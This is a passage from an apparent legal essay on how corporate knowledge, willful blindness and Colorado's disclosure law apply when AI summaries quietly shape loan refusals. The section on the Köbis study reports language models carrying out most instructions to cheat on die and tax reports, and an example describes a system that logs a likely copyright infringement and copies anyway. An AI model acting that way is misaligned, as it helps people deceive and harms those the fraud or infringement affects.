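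### Adding facts is easier than adding guilt

Separating facts from intentions resolves some of this disagreement. If one employee knows a customer's name and another knows the address, it is natural to say that their employer knows where to send a letter. Intentions do not combine in this way. Three careless employees may do a great deal of damage without any of them meaning to. In an earlier case about an airline, the D.C. Circuit said that employees' individual acts of negligence cannot be added together to create a wrongful corporate intent.

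Knowing that something is false or unlawful lies somewhere between the two. People often have to infer it from several facts, and nobody does so if no one person has all the facts. Whether it is fair to attribute the conclusion to a company depends on how obvious it would have been to someone who had them all.

Suppose the lender's refusal letters say that it has assessed the applicant's full income, and a statute prohibits knowingly giving applicants false information. The purchasing manager knows that the summaries omit some income. The officers know what the letters say and that they themselves decide from the summaries. Anyone who knew all of this would see that some letters were false, so under the First Circuit's approach the lender would probably have the knowledge the statute requires. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the applicants would have to prove that one individual knew all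 of it, or that the lender was reckless or deliberately ignorant.

If the applicants must prove that the lender knew it was refusing creditworthy people, the analyst's figures become important. But combining them with the manager's warning gives only a suspicion, because a weaker economy might explain the rise in refusals. Even an employee who knew everything their colleagues knew would have had to compare the summaries with the full files to be sure. A court that found that the lender knew would be going beyond combining what its employees knew and adding a conclusion that none of them had reached.

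The question is harder still if nobody noticed the defect. Suppose the summaries omit pension income more often for applicants over 65, and no employee of the developer or the lender knows this. Adding together what the employees know would not reveal the pattern. Yet the lender's servers contain every full file and every summary, and comparing them would reveal it. Whether the lender knows about the pattern depends on whether the contents of its computers count as its knowledge.

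This gap grows as organisations use software to read files. When officers read full files, somebody at the lender had at least seen each applicant's pension. Now perhaps nobody has, which leaves less and less knowledge for a doctrine that adds together what employees know.

### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

Singapore's highest court faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies by algorithm on a platform that Quoine ran. One of B2C2's founders, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the software lacked enough market data to set a normal price. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's platform left the software short of data, and it sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

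B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 knew about the mistake. But the trades were automatic, and no human at B2C2 knew about them at the time.

The majority looked to Boonen's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so the majority thought the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. Boonen had not set the fallback price to exploit somebody's mistake, so the contracts stood. In dissent, Jonathan Mance would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

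The majority's approach suits a program whose author works for the company using it. But the lender bought its software, so what the programmers knew belongs to the developer, and the programmers may not have known about the pension problem either. A language model learns to shorten documents from examples, not from a written rule to leave out pensions, and its developers must test it to find out what it omits. The lender's closest equivalent to Boonen is whoever chose the settings, who may have known only that the summaries would fit on one page.

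Mance's question is more useful for gross errors than for the pension pattern. An honest officer who saw a file beside a summary that left out the applicant's entire salary would immediately realise the summary was wrong. But the officer would have to compare hundreds of files to notice that older applicants fared worse.

### Treating the servers as part of the mind

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of the mind of a person who relies on it to remember things. Diamantis (2020) applies this idea to companies in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, arguing that the law must sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" the information on its servers and "intends" the decisions its automated systems reach.

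In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, Diamantis argues that this is necessary because many of the most important laws on corporate misconduct require purpose or knowledge, so proving that a programmer was careless does not help. He would treat a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role as having the same mental state as a company whose employees behaved the same way. The employment model in the previous section makes a company answer for an algorithm's harm, while this proposal supplies the mental state that the harm alone does not prove.

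The comparison with employees gives a fairly clear answer about individual applicants. If a clerk had read the full file and written the summary, the lender would have known about the applicant's pension through the clerk. The software processed the same file in the clerk's place, so the lender should count as knowing about the pension too. That would help an applicant whose refusal letter falsely said the lender had assessed all their income.

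It is less clear that the lender would know about the pattern. A clerk can leave pensions out of hundreds of summaries over a year without noticing that most of the applicants were over 65. If the software is treated strictly like a clerk, it gives the lender no more knowledge than that clerk would have had. To attribute more knowledge to the lender, a court would have to say that software can detect things a clerk would miss, and that a company using it should be held to a higher standard. That may be reasonable, but it would not treat people and machines equally.

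*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. The system's goals would help show what those people intended, its predictions would help show what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards would help show how much care they took. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved and label each link heavy, moderate or light. Choices that made the harm foreseeable or fell short of reasonable care would get heavier labels. The AI systems are in the graph to help the court trace the harm back to people and companies, and only those people and companies could be liable.

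Logs are especially important in this scheme. In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a system records a high probability that copying a source would infringe copyright, then copies it anyway. They compare such records to the internal safety studies that courts have long accepted as evidence of what manufacturers knew. If the lender's software had logged "pension document not included" thousands of times, the lender could hardly claim the problem was unforeseeable.

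Mukherjee and Chang's closest case to the lender's is *Louis v. SafeRent*, which concerned software that scored rental applicants. The applicants alleged that it gave too much weight to credit history and too little to government housing vouchers, and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The court refused to dismiss the housing discrimination claims against a landlord that used the scores. SafeRent later settled and agreed to limit how it scored people with vouchers. Mukherjee and Chang would give the landlord its own link to the software, with a weight that depended on how carefully it had chosen and used the product.

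The case supports holding deployers accountable for the tools they choose, but we can learn little from it about corporate knowledge. American housing law covers practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect even if nobody intended it, and the applicants had also plausibly alleged that the landlord knew about the effect, so it did not matter whether the software's information counted as the landlord's own.

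Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that developers should not be able to deny knowledge of risks described in their training data, though they leave the limits to the courts. Without tight limits, this rule would be far too broad. A large language model's training data mentions almost every risk that anyone has written about, so its developer would be treated as knowing about nearly all of them. A warning the system logged about a particular file is much better evidence of knowledge, because it connects the risk to something that actually happened.

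### A formula for corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure what a company knows. The basic unit is a pipeline, which is any procedure the company could use to establish a fact, such as searching its documents and having a language model check the results. A pipeline scores highly if it is fast and reliable:

score = 1 / (1 + *T*/*τ*) × (1 − *e*)

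Here *T* is the expected time the pipeline takes, *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context, and *e* is the total error rate. A pipeline can fail because it retrieves the wrong material, because a model's output misrepresents that material, or because the final check gets the answer wrong. If these errors are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available pipeline, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold.

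Suppose the lender could find out about the missing pensions in two ways. Its officers could reread 2,000 files, which would take 30 working days and give the wrong answer 5% of the time. Or software could compare the files with the summaries in one day, with error rates of 4% for retrieval, 5% for misstatement and 10% for the final check. With a reference time of ten days, the officers' score is 1/(1 + 3) × 0.95, or about 0.24, and the software's is 1/(1 + 0.1) × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.75. The lender's score is the higher of the two, 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.7, so the lender "knows" about the pensions.

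Perrier distinguishes actual knowledge, which requires the company to have run the pipeline, from constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to somebody who ought to have known. The lender has only constructive knowledge, because it could have run the comparison but didn't. Companies would have to support claims about reliability with a "validation certificate", which records how long a pipeline takes and a cautious estimate of its errors. Courts could then examine what the company was able to find out, instead of arguing over what a director remembered.

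The result depends heavily on numbers that somebody has to choose. If the court set the reference time at two days instead of ten, the software's score would fall to 0.55 and the lender would no longer count as knowing. In Perrier's simulation, an invented company searched its records by keyword and found the right documents without error in 5.9 seconds. It scored 0.63, below the threshold of 0.7, while a rival that took about two seconds scored 0.83. It is odd to say that a company does not know something it can reliably find in six seconds. The simulation uses a small collection of made-up documents, and Perrier leaves it to future research to base the thresholds on what regulators do in practice.

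A company that tests less can also get a lower cautious score, and so be treated as knowing less. The certificate uses an upper limit on each error rate, and the limit is higher when the test is small. Suppose the lender tested the final check on 2,000 files and found errors in 10%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 13%, and the pipeline's cautious score is 0.72 if the other two rates are certain. If the lender had found the same error rate in only 100 files, the limit would be 22% and the score 0.64. Perrier partly deals with this by suggesting that using a high-stakes system without validating it is evidence of recklessness, but a company that did a token test could still benefit.

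### Should a fact count because a company could look it up?

The best argument for counting retrievable facts is that looking them up now takes so little effort. A board had a reasonable excuse for not knowing something that its staff would have needed months in an archive to find. Perrier argues that the excuse is much weaker if a search would have found it in milliseconds. This extends the reasoning in the Bank of New England case. If a company cannot escape liability by dividing knowledge among its employees, it is hard to see why leaving that knowledge on a server should protect it.

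But a search finds only what somebody thinks to look for. The Bank of New England's records listed each of McDonough's cheques as a separate item, so a search for items above $10,000 would have found nothing. Somebody first had to think of adding up the cheques he presented together. The lender's software could compare pension omissions by age within a day, but just as easily by postcode, employer or month of application. The lender's servers contain answers to an enormous number of questions that nobody has thought of, and it would be strange to say that the lender knows all those answers.

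In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis draws a related distinction between knowledge and information, which he thinks other scholars have missed. He warns that prosecutors can exploit uncertainty in the law to accuse companies of knowing something when they were only negligent in handling information. The D.C. Circuit had the same worry in *SAIC*. This worry also explains why his proposal for the extended corporate mind says only that courts must "sometimes" treat stored information as known.

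How much a retrievable fact should count therefore depends on the legal claim. In negligence, the court asks what a reasonable lender would have found out, so an easy and obvious search is highly relevant even if nobody ran it. In a fraud or criminal case, the fact that someone could have run the search should not be enough, because almost any careless company would then count as dishonest. The argument that the company knew is much stronger if the software sent an alert to somebody whose job was to read it. A company should not be able to ignore an alert because nobody read it, just as it should not be able to ignore a customer's letter because nobody opened it. A manager who sees the question and decides not to run the search may be willfully blind, which is a separate basis for liability.

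A rule that treated everything on a server as known to the organisation would also make it risky to keep good records. The narrower rule still carries some of that risk, since alerts are records too, but it does not penalise a lender merely for storing files that let others check its decisions.

### Looking at the system instead

Courts could avoid much of this difficulty if they did not first have to find the knowledge in a person or a database. Elise Bant, in *Catching the corporate conscience*, proposes a model called systems intentionality, in which a company's systems, policies and practices express its state of mind. A court would examine how the company organised its work and for what purpose, without having to identify a guilty individual or add up what different employees knew.

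Several judges endorsed this approach in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The case concerned a college that enrolled students in courses paid for with government loans. To bring in more money, the college removed its two safeguards against enrolling people who did not want or could not manage a course. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that the judges unanimously found the college's conduct unconscionable (roughly, against good conscience) and held its chief executive liable as an accessory.

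*The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (Bant, 2024) describes the decision as finding that companies think and act directly through their systems, but the judges did not all support that model to the same degree. Cheong, a legal scholar, writes that Justice Gordon expressly adopted a systems-based approach and that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported the relevant reasoning. According to Bant's own entry in the University of Western Australia's research records, Justice Edelman, writing separately, also cited the model and reached a consistent result. Four of the seven judges therefore gave it some support, which is a lot for a recent academic theory. Cheong contrasts this with English law, which still lacks a stable framework for faults spread across an organisation.

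The model is particularly suited to quiet influence because it does not depend on what anyone noticed. Bant has since applied it to public bodies, partly because governments are automating so much of their work. She argues that investigations into what ministers or officials personally knew can distract from what was wrong with the organisation. Asking each of the lender's officers what they knew about a summary could distract in the same way.

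The lender's system took in complete files and gave its officers shortened ones, and nobody routinely checked what had been lost. It also led to refusals for low income even though the purchasing manager knew that some income was missing. A court could infer that the lender accepted the risk of wrongful refusals in return for faster decisions, at least after the developer had warned it. It would be harder to infer that the lender wanted to refuse good applicants, since it loses business by doing so.

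The Australian college had created its safeguards to deal with a risk it already understood, so removing them revealed a good deal about its priorities. The lender's officers, by contrast, read full files because lenders had always done so, and the lender may never have thought of this as a safeguard. A similar inference about the lender would be much stronger if it had required officers to check an applicant's payslips before refusing a loan, then dropped the requirement because it slowed them down. If nobody knew about the pension defect and the lender had tested the product sensibly, its system would reveal an honest attempt to save time, and the applicants would still have no guilty state of mind to rely on.

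## Liability for choosing not to find out

The lender's director declined to compare decisions made from the summaries with decisions made from the full files. If the director did this to avoid learning whether the decisions differed, a court may treat the director as having known that they did, under the doctrine of willful blindness. English judges developed the doctrine in the nineteenth century, and American courts long used it mainly in criminal cases, for instance against a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately avoids opening it.

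### The copied deep fryer

The leading US authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB had a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell the design, but didn't tell him where the design came from. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer did not infringe any of the patents he had found.

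SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent. That claim requires knowledge, and there was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew about the patent until SEB sued Sunbeam. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the verdict against Pentalpha by eight votes to one, because willful blindness was enough. It has two parts:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
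2. The defendant takes deliberate steps to avoid learning that fact.

Pentalpha had researched the market and thought SEB's fryer was worth copying. Its chief executive, John Sham, was named as an inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for sale abroad usually carry no US patent markings. A jury could infer that he thought the fryer was probably patented. The judges also thought he had avoided finding out, because they could see no reason for not telling the lawyer about the copying except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

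A lender could do the same with an audit. Suppose its director hires a consultant to test the summaries but does not mention the developer's warning that they omit some income. The consultant checks them for false statements, finds few, and reports that they are accurate. The report makes the director look diligent, but leaving out the warning would be good evidence of willful blindness.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the Supreme Court had never before held that willful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge. The decision could therefore affect every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented partly because the Court had taken that step in a patent case without hearing from criminal defence lawyers.

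### Believing, risking and failing to notice

In *Global-Tech*, the US Supreme Court distinguished willful blindness from two lesser kinds of fault. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. A negligent person should have known of the risk but did not.

Suppose the director thinks there is a 20% chance that the summaries are causing wrongful refusals. Continuing to use them could be reckless, because the harm would be large and a test would be cheap. But the director is not willfully blind, even after blocking the test, because 20% is not a high probability. A director who blocked the test after putting the chance at 90% would be willfully blind. The Court did not say what percentage counts as a high probability, and a jury will rarely have a percentage anyway, so the jury has to infer what the director believed from emails, meetings and conduct.

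The lower court had held Pentalpha liable for deliberately disregarding a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a risk can be known without being highly probable, and someone can disregard a risk without actively trying to avoid the truth.

It is less clear how active the effort must be. The Court cited with approval one earlier appeals decision that applied the doctrine to a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate", and another that applied it to strong suspicion combined with "active indifference to the truth". Those phrases might cover a director who reads a warning and does not answer it, but *Global-Tech* itself seems to require more. Cancelling a comparison that an analyst has proposed is plainly a deliberate step, but it is arguable whether never replying to the analyst's email is one.

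The False Claims Act, the statute behind the *SAIC* case, sets a lower standard for the "deliberate ignorance" that it counts as knowledge. In *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a dispute about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court described deliberately ignorant defendants as people who are aware of a substantial risk that their statements are false and intentionally avoid checking. A substantial risk is easier to prove than a high probability. The government can also rely on reckless disregard, which doesn't require avoidance. If the lender claimed payment under a government loan guarantee and falsely certified that it had assessed every applicant's full income, the director who put the risk at 20% could make the lender liable under the Act without being willfully blind under *Global-Tech*.

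Willful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, not for intent. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that helping someone else commit a crime usually requires intending the crime to succeed, so knowing about it and being indifferent is not enough. A director who expected wrongful refusals and avoided finding proof did not necessarily want them to happen.

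### Is it as bad as knowing?

The usual moral argument compares two directors. The first orders the comparison, learns that the summaries cause a thousand wrongful refusals a year, and keeps using them because they save money. The second expects the same result, cancels the comparison to avoid seeing it, and also keeps using the summaries. Both expose the same applicants to the same loss for the same reason. The second only has a better excuse, and rewarding that director for creating it would be perverse.

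Kennedy was not convinced that choosing not to find out is always as blameworthy as knowing. He compared a lawyer who knowingly arranges false testimony with a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying. Many people would judge the defence lawyer less harshly, because an accused person needs someone to present their side. He suggested that blame might depend on a person's reasons for staying ignorant, and thought legislators should settle the matter.

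In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that willful ignorance can be as culpable as knowledge, but isn't always. On his account, people have a duty to inform themselves before they do something that may harm others. Willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge only when the breach of that duty is serious enough to make up for the missing knowledge. Someone who had a good reason not to find out, or who would have found it very burdensome to do so, may be much less culpable than someone who knew.

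The lender's director has a weak defence on either ground, since the comparison would cost far less than the harm the summaries do. But suppose another lender keeps applicants' ethnicity from its staff so that nobody can discriminate. Its director suspects that the summaries are less favourable to one ethnic group, but refuses to let anyone collect the data that would confirm it. That director may well satisfy both parts of *Global-Tech*, even though the refusal was meant to protect applicants. Sarch's condition would let a court treat the two directors differently, whereas the Supreme Court's formula ignores the reason for the avoidance. This difference is a good argument for applying the doctrine more narrowly, though it doesn't help a company that avoids an inexpensive test because it fears the result.

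### Three directors

In the first case, a director receives a clear warning. The analyst writes that refusals rose in the month the summaries arrived, although the applicants were no riskier and the economy had not changed. The analyst adds that the purchasing manager says the summaries omit some income, and proposes comparing them with the full files. The director replies, "You are probably right, but I don't want that on file," and cancels the comparison. This is willful blindness, because the director believed that the summaries were probably causing wrongful refusals and acted to prevent anyone from confirming it.

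This case is strong largely because of the director's reply. If the analyst had reported only that refusals were up, the director could have blamed the economy. If the director had replied only that the comparison was too expensive, he or she might have been reckless or simply stingy. The director must also suspect the specific fact that the legal claim requires. A director who thinks the summaries are "probably not very good" does not yet believe that the lender is sending applicants false letters about their income.

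Even repeated warnings may not be enough. In 2014 American prosecutors charged FedEx with distributing drugs for illegal online pharmacies, and alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had told it several times that such sales were unlawful. They dropped the charges four days into the trial. According to Just Security, the judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. The prosecutors gave no reason, and the charges required proof of intent as well as knowledge, so the case does not settle any question about willful blindness. But it suggests that a warning about a general type of problem is much weaker evidence than one about a particular customer or, for the lender, a particular product.

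The director might also have honestly believed that nothing was wrong. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". A director who received the analyst's email, asked the developer about it and sincerely accepted a reassuring answer could rely on this exception. *Global-Tech* does not state the exception, which was one of Kennedy's complaints.

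Suppose a director reads the monthly profit figures and knows that officers use some sort of AI, but has never wondered what the summaries leave out. This director doesn't believe that any problem is highly probable and isn't avoiding finding out about one. The director may be negligent, perhaps badly so, but is not willfully blind, even if every competent colleague would have asked.

This produces an awkward incentive, because an inattentive director is safer than an attentive one, and receiving the analyst's email leaves a director worse off. The limit is still defensible where the penalty is prison or a finding of fraud, because a person who never suspected anything has not chosen to deceive anyone. Applicants can pursue the inattentive director's employer for carelessness if they have a claim that does not require knowledge.

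A director who bought a system that keeps no logs is harder to classify. Suppose the product deletes each summary once the officer decides. When refusals rise, nobody can see what the officers read. The lender could run the old files through the product again, but the developer may have changed the model since then, so the new summaries could differ from the ones that caused the harm.

When the director bought the product, however, they did not suspect a particular defect. They may have wanted to save on storage or to limit how many copies of applicants' private data the lender held. Under *Global-Tech*, a person must believe that a fact probably exists and then avoid learning it. This director destroyed the means of learning about any defect before having reason to believe that a particular one existed.

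One can reasonably argue that this is still willful blindness. Deleting every summary hides far more than cancelling one comparison. We also hold drunk drivers responsible for crashes they were in no state to prevent, because they chose to drink before driving. By the same reasoning, a director who made it impossible to discover defects should not benefit from that when one appears.

The difficulty is that a court would then have to treat the director as having known about whatever defect later emerged, even one the developer had not foreseen. The drunk driver at least knew what kind of accident drinking causes. It would be fairer to treat the purchase as willful blindness only when the director already expected a particular kind of harm and rejected logging because of what it would reveal. If the developer had disclosed that the summaries omit income and offered logs at no extra cost, and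 the director declined so that no applicant's lawyer could obtain them, both parts of the Supreme Court's test would be met from the start.

Few buyers will put such a motive in writing. For the rest, a legal duty to keep records would be more honest than pretending that a buyer who only wanted to save money knew about a defect. If the analyst reports the rise in refusals after the purchase and asks to switch logging on, a director who refuses because the logs would probably confirm the problem is in the same position as the one who cancelled the comparison.

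### One person suspects and another looks away

The cases of the three directors are simpler than a real organisation, where the person who suspects a fault often has no power to act on it. Suppose the analyst is nearly certain that the summaries are at fault but tells only a friend. The director, who has heard nothing, cancels all optional testing to meet a budget. Neither of them is willfully blind, because that requires the same person to believe there is probably a fault and to avoid confirming it.

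Even a court that combines what employees know should not combine the analyst's suspicion with the director's budget cut to find that the lender suspected the problem and avoided confirming it. Avoidance in this doctrine means acting in order not to learn something, and the director was only trying to save money, whatever the analyst suspected. The D.C. Circuit's objection to finding a company guilty by combining what innocent employees knew applies with even more force here.

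The position changes if somebody arranged the separation on purpose. Suppose a head of lending suspects the summaries and tells the analyst to stop sending refusal figures to the board. The directors don't know about the problem, but the head of lending suspected it and stopped the lender from confirming it. Because the head of lending is an employee doing the job, a court can attribute that state of mind to the lender in the ordinary way. Similarly, Pentalpha's lawyer knew nothing about the copying, but his ignorance did not help the company because Sham had decided what to tell him.

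Software can also detect a problem that nobody at the company suspects. Suppose a lender's monitoring tool would flag the rise in refusals, but an administrator has turned off its alerts because there were too many. The tool's calculation is not a belief, and the administrator did not expect any particular alert. The lender was careless to leave nobody reading the warnings, but a court could call it willfully blind only if somebody had turned the alerts off, or left them off, expecting them to reveal a problem.

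### Summaries in the boardroom

Directors can also miss a warning if they use AI to read the document that contains it. An Australian judge considered this possibility in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case about the casino operator Star Entertainment. The company regulator, ASIC, had sued Star's former executives and directors over their handling of money laundering and other criminal risks. The court found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties, but dismissed the case against seven former non-executive directors (ASIC, *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*). The chief executive received a A$700,000 penalty and a six-year disqualification, and the legal officer received a A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year disqualification (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026).

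AI was not central to that outcome. It came up because, according to Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), some directors had argued that they received too much material to read and absorb. Justice Michael Lee had some sympathy with the complaint. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting* quotes his description of modern board papers as "an electronic publishing project". Directors read what looks important, scan some of the rest, and assume that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming. The managers who prepare the papers have a reason to include everything, because nobody can then accuse them of hiding something.

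AI summaries are an obvious response, and Lee thought it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He saw considerable potential in this. But Mondaq's *Star decision* reports his view that using summaries in place of careful reading would "warrant caution", since using AI badly may increase a director's legal exposure. He advised boards to adopt formal policies and not to "just wink at" informal use. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, endorsed this advice and suggested that boards might require managers to disclose when they have used AI in a board report, how they used it and what they checked.

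A board that tolerates informal use knows that its members use AI and may prefer not to hear the details. This does not make it willfully blind to everything that follows, because it need not believe that any particular summary has left out something vital. Lee was giving advice about prudent governance and applying a standard of care. As Bell quotes him, directors must enquire when facts have awoken their suspicion or "would have awoken the suspicion of a prudent director". The second condition covers directors who never thought to ask, whom *Global-Tech* does not cover. However, directors generally owe this duty to their company, so the applicants the lender refused could not use it to recover their losses.

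Informal summaries make willful blindness harder to prove. Suppose an analyst's warning is on page 340 of the board papers, and a director reads only an AI summary that omits it. Such warnings often qualify a good headline result, and AI summaries of financial reports tended to drop qualifications like these. The director never suspected a problem. A claimant who finds page 340 will say that the director received the warning, and the director will truthfully answer that they never saw it. Unless someone kept the summary, nobody will be able to tell this director from one who read the warning and chose not to investigate.

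### Vague goals and deniability

The director in that example did not set out to avoid anything, but experiments suggest that people behave less honestly when they can leave the details to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people instruct machines when cheating pays. In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six earned six cents whatever the die had shown. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way.

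| How people reported | What they had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Personally | The result of each roll | 95% |
| Through rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through examples | One of three sets of past reports to train on | About 50% |
| Through a goal | A dial setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, regardless of the method they were given, and their honesty fell in almost the same pattern as before. The researchers think this is because people who write rules have to spell out the lie, while people who set a goal can get it without asking for it.

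The 85% figure for goals is not a reliable estimate of how many people consciously decided to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accurate end counted as honest, so somebody who turned it at random would have counted as dishonest about as often, six times out of seven (86%). The researchers did get similar results when they relabelled the dial and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. Each participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating.

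Deniability cannot explain the whole pattern either. People who wrote explicit rules had no deniability, yet they were honest much less often than people who reported for themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this result. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers.

In two later studies, people gave written instructions to other people and to language models. With the die rolls, participants requested no more cheating from machines than from humans. When reporting earnings subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and humans 85.0%. Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied. Humans carried out between a quarter and two-fifths of the instructions to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to comply. The models carried out about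 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The newest of these models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The dial results do not depend on these rates, because the program used there only adjusted numbers.

The second and fourth studies are replications by the same team. Later work has mostly built on the findings without repeating the studies. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models how people choose AI agents to act for them, but assumes that delegation does not change how bad wrongdoing feels, so it cannot test the proposed explanation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, cites other experiments in which delegating to artificial agents encouraged people to be more generous. The effect therefore probably depends on the task and on what the interface lets people leave unsaid.

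When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answers were correct. Participants who chose the dishonest examples avoided having to state the lie, but most of them probably knew they would get one. A court could call that ordinary knowledge, proved by circumstantial evidence, rather than willful blindness, and would not need *Global-Tech*. Kennedy made a similar point about Pentalpha, whose efforts to avoid proof might themselves have shown that it knew.

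The experiments did not test the legal effect of deniability. Participants faced no lawsuits, fines or questions from colleagues, so the results cannot show whether the threat of liability would have made them more honest or only vaguer. They also wanted the false reports, whereas a lender loses business when it refuses good applicants. A closer parallel would be a director who tells a developer to "keep defaults as low as possible" and does not ask how. If the product then ignores income that is hard to verify, the director's instruction encouraged that result without asking for it. To prove willful blindness, the applicants would still have to show that the director thought this was probably happening. The instruction would at least be in writing, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

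## Laws written for AI-influenced decisions

An employer is liable for its staff only if one of them did something wrong, and collective knowledge and willful blindness both depend on what somebody knew or suspected. Legislators can drop these conditions. They can require any company that uses AI in loan decisions to tell applicants that it does, keep records and offer to review refusals. They can also penalise a company that does none of this, even if all its employees were careful and honest. Similarly, a shop that must list allergens breaks the rules if it leaves one off, whether or not anyone there knew the food contained it.

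The people the lender refused have no reason to suspect that AI was involved, and no judge-made doctrine requires the lender to tell them, so a duty to do so would be valuable in itself. But legislators have to define influence in advance. A broad definition would cover trivial uses such as spell-checking, while a narrow one would leave out some of the software that steers decisions.

### Colorado's definition of influence

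Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems and required risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The AI industry and eventually the White House objected. The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops those duties and relies mainly on disclosure. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

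The act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Its duties begin when the output of "automated decision-making technology" materially influences such a decision, which means that it meets two conditions:

- The output is a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one.
- The output affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering" how somebody makes the decision.

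This definition fits quiet influence well. It applies even if nobody noticed the influence or was careless about it, and even if the software recommended nothing. When the lender's summaries leave out income and its officers then refuse a thousand people they would otherwise have approved, the influence is more than trivial and affects the outcome.

### The exception for summaries

However, the act's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes some tools, including those that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". If the lender's product falls within this exclusion, the act imposes no duty to give notice, keep records or offer a review, regardless of how many decisions the summaries changed.

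The refused applicants' lawyer could dispute this. The exclusion refers to a tool "used by an individual", which fits an officer who pastes a long file into a chatbot better than a lender that runs 50,000 applications a year through the same product before any officer opens them.

The lawyer could also point to a separate exclusion, which removes some uses of the technology from the definition of a consequential decision. It covers summaries for human review only if the system makes no inference, such as a score, classification or prediction, that materially influences the outcome. The legislature would have had little need for that condition if it thought summarising tools were always exempt. Software that selects which parts of an applicant's income are worth mentioning has arguably made an inference.

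The lender can answer more simply that its product shortens files and its officers read the results. An "inference" in that list most naturally means a conclusion about the applicant, such as a high chance of default, rather than a choice about what to include in the shortened file. A court would probably agree with the lender, although none has yet interpreted the wording.

The legislature had a sensible reason to make an exception for summaries, since few people would want a legal notice every time a recruiter used AI to tidy up interview notes. But the exception depends on the form of a tool's output, and a summary that omits a loan applicant's pension can do as much harm as a low score. It also gives developers a reason to remove the score and keep the summary. A better exception would cover summaries only when the person deciding also reads the relevant parts of the original file. The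 recruiter, who was at the interview, would still be exempt from giving notice, but a lender who relied on the summary alone would not.

### What an applicant would gain

Suppose the developer adds a line to each summary that rates the applicant's income as strong, adequate or weak. The rating is a classification, so the product is now covered if the rating materially influences decisions.

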